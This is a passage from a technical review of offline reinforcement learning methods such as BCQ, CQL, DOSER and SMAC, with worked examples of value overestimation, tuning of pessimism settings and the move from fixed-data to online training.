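The earlier two-state example lets us separate training from action choice. In state 2, the logged action gives a reward of 1 and an unseen action gives 0, but the table entry for the unseen action stays at its initial value of 2. With γ = 0.9, continuing from state 1 to state 2 has a true value of 0.9. We add a second logged action in state 1, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes this action if it starts in state 1 and takes the logged action if it starts in state 2.

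| Where the filter applies | Predicted value of continuing | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Training target only | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Action choice only | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |

Filtering only the target gives correct values for every recorded action, but the agent still takes the unseen action in state 2. Filtering only the action choice stops the agent from taking it, but the wrong value has already spread to state 1, so the agent continues there when it should stop, even though it takes only recorded actions. With a network, filtering only the choice could do worse, because diverging targets can also distort the values of all the recorded actions.

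The Atari benchmark did not test BCQ with the filter applied only in training or only in action choice, so the evidence on networks is indirect. Behaviour value estimation improved with a ranking penalty, which fits the second row of the table because the method's targets already left out unseen actions.

In continuous control tasks, Kumar and colleagues measured how far the highest value among randomly chosen actions exceeded the value of the recorded action. The difference was positive for BEAR, which keeps unsupported actions out of its targets by keeping its policy close to the behaviour policy. On expert data for the Hopper robot, this difference grew throughout training, and the policy eventually got worse. The difference was generally negative for CQL. A network can therefore overvalue unsupported actions even when its targets exclude them. But BEAR also restricts action choice, so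 the experiment did not test the training safeguard alone.

Other studies change training and action choice together. When *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removed its policy constraint entirely, returns fell almost to zero and value estimates far exceeded the returns in the dataset. Because that method trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, the result is weak evidence about which stage mattered. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) theoretically analyzes an algorithm that excludes poorly covered actions from both value updates and policy improvement. Its guarantee compares the learned policy only with the best policy that stays within the covered actions.

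### What constraint and pessimism cost

BCQ usually only matched its noise-free behaviour policy in the Atari benchmark, so Fujimoto and colleagues described the result as closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning.

The threshold τ explains much of this. Averaged over all episodes, the recorded agent acted at random about 16% of the time. In a game with 18 actions, its preferred action had a probability of about 0.85 and each of the others about 0.009, a ratio of 0.01. With an accurate behaviour model, any τ between 0.01 and 1 would leave only the recorded agent's preferred action in each state, so the Q-network would not affect the choice. BCQ could improve on the recorded agent only where the behaviour model failed to distinguish similar states. Data from many policies leave more actions to choose from, which may be why BCQ did so well on the replay data for simplified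 Breakout.

BCQ thus discards rare actions even when the dataset has enough records to estimate their returns well. If an action appears 10,000 times among a million records of one state, its average return is known quite precisely, but BCQ can still exclude it because its share is only 1%. A threshold on the number of records would keep the action, but records are hard to count when states are images that seldom repeat exactly.

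Pessimism has a similar drawback. In the four-action example with α = 1, the fourth action's value drops from a correct 9 to 3.7. This fits the earlier result of Santos and colleagues, in which plain DQN overtook CQL once the data included every state-action pair. The size of the drawback depends on the task, though. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained a scheduling agent on random schedules with CQL's penalty, and it still outperformed the methods that had generated its data. When the recorded agent chooses at random, all actions are about equally common, so the penalty mostly lowers values that are far above the rest.

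Value estimates can also diverge downwards. The Atari benchmark included KL-control, a method from *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) that adds the logarithm of the behaviour model's probability for the chosen action to the reward. An action with a probability of 0.02 lowers the reward by 3.9, while the benchmark limited the game's reward to 0.5. KL-control often started well and then failed as its value estimates became hugely negative. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable.

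### Choosing the settings without the environment

A developer has to choose τ or α before the agent acts, and the best choice depends on the dataset. Kumar and colleagues used a different α (0.5, 1 or 4) for each of their three kinds of Atari data. For continuous control, they adjusted α automatically to keep the penalty near a chosen level. In one maze task, the success rate was 53% with automatic adjustment and 21% with α fixed at 5.

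The developer must then choose the budget. With a budget of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and predictions fell as low as −1 million. With a budget of 10, predictions on some datasets of human demonstrations rose above 1 million. A budget of 5 avoided both problems on those data. Kumar and colleagues found these values using only predictions on the dataset, without running the policy, and a developer with only records could do the same. This check can rule out absurd settings but cannot rank plausible ones, such as α = 0.1 and α = 1 in the four-action example, where all the predictions look reasonable but the agents behave differently.

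The length of training is another setting that developers have no established way to choose offline, as Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the effectiveness of policy constraints depends crucially on their scale, and proposes adjusting the scale during training so that developers do not have to tune it for each dataset.

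### More selective and less pessimistic methods

A uniform penalty treats promising and disastrous unrecorded actions alike. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to tell them apart in *Beyond Penalization*. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from recorded actions and states. DOSER classifies an action or state as outside the data if a model reconstructs it badly.

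DOSER uses a learned model of the environment to predict the state that an action outside the data would lead to. It counts the action as beneficial if that state is familiar and worth at least as much as the state that the best supported action leads to. Suppose the best supported action has a value of 5 and leads to a state worth 4, while an action outside the data leads to a familiar state worth 6. The second action gets a bonus of 6 − 4 = 2, and training pulls its value towards 5 + 2 = 7, ignoring a scaling factor. If its predicted state were unfamiliar or worth less than 4, training would pull the action's value towards the lowest possible return.

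Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on continuous-control tasks, especially with sub-optimal data. DOSER still has to extrapolate, since its environment model predicts the results of actions that nobody took in those states. Their performance guarantee therefore includes terms for errors in the model and in the detection of unfamiliar data. The comparison also leaves out the immediate reward, so an action with a low immediate reward could count as beneficial if it led to a good state.

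Other researchers aim to make strong pessimism unnecessary. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine CQL's penalty with targets that use several recorded rewards in a row. A setting λ between 0 and 1 gives more weight to longer stretches of the record. In the long run, these targets value the next state as a mixture:

λ × (average value of the recorded actions) + (1 − λ) × (value under the learned policy)

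In the four-action example, the recorded average is 4.56 and a greedy policy's value is 9. With λ = 0.7, the mixture is 5.89, so the target for a reward of 1 is 6.83, compared with 9.91 for DQN and 5.95 for BCQ. The mixture removes much of the overestimate before any penalty applies, and a mild penalty can deal with the rest. However, the mixture also biases the values towards the behaviour policy, so they no longer converge to those of the best policy.

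Kim and Oh found that their method worked across a wide range of penalty strengths, whereas CQL's performance is highly sensitive to α. Their method also outperformed earlier methods with one-step targets on their continuous-control benchmark. The gain should be smallest where the recorded behaviour is poor, as in the MountainCar replay data, because the mixture then keeps the values low.

### Moving from fixed data to online training

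A developer may train a reasonable policy on a fixed dataset and then let the agent improve it by collecting new data. The new data restores corrective feedback, but performance often drops as soon as online training begins.

The two safeguards leave the network with different value estimates before this change. BCQ's filter keeps the agent from acting on wrong values but does not necessarily correct them. If the developer removes the filter in the four-action example, the agent immediately takes the fourth action, because its value is still 9. If the action is really worth 0 and each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way, the agent needs six tries before it returns to an action worth 5 (assuming it has also learned not to overvalue the third). CQL has already lowered such values, so the agent is less likely to take harmful actions. But it is slow to discover that an undervalued action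 is good, since a greedy agent does not try it.

Pessimism can cause a drop too. Suppose a good action is worth 5 but has a predicted value of 2, and a poor action is worth 3 but has a predicted value of 1. If random exploration tries the poor action several times, its estimate rises above 2 and the agent switches to that action. The agent returns to the good action only after new experience has corrected the good action's estimate too.

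Two common remedies keep part of the safeguard online, by continuing to regularise the values or by keeping the policy close to the data. According to *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026), the second can prevent the drop in performance, but it tends to slow adaptation and lower final performance.

They also question whether missing data fully explain the drop. In two environments, they enlarged the dataset until offline training could find optimal policies, and online training still quickly undid what the agents had learned. To look for an explanation in the networks' weights, they gradually blended the weights of an offline agent with those of the same agent after online training, and measured the reward of each blend. In two robot tasks, the blends from all the earlier methods performed worse than either original agent, and these methods also suffered a drop during fine-tuning. In a Hopper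 task, reward rose steadily from the offline weights to the online weights for three of the four methods, and those three had no drop. The correspondence is suggestive, but real training need not follow a straight path between the two sets of weights.

SMAC, their own method, trains the offline values to rise towards actions common in successful recorded episodes. In all six tasks, it moved to online training without a drop in performance, and in four of them it reduced the total reward lost during online training by 34% to 58% compared with the best alternative. Kim and Oh also avoided the initial drop by continuing online with their multi-step targets and no penalty.

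SMAC cannot transfer directly to DQN because it uses the slope of the value as the action changes, and joystick moves are separate options with no slope between them. Multi-step targets don't need this slope and would fit DQN's training loop. However, Kim and Oh ran their experiments in continuous control, so the targets' effect on a DQN that moves from fixed to online data is still untested.
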